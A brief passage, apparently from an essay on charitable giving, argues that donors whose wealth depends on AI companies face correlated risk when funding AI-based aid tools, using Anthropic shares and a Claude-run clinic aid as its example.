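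AI tools are an awkward choice for this kind of donor. If a crash forces AI companies to stop selling their models below cost, the tools could become more expensive to run just as the grants for them shrink. Bed nets that a charity has already delivered would keep working. If a donor holds Anthropic shares and pays for a clinic aid that runs on Claude, both the money for the grant and the price of the model depend on Anthropic.
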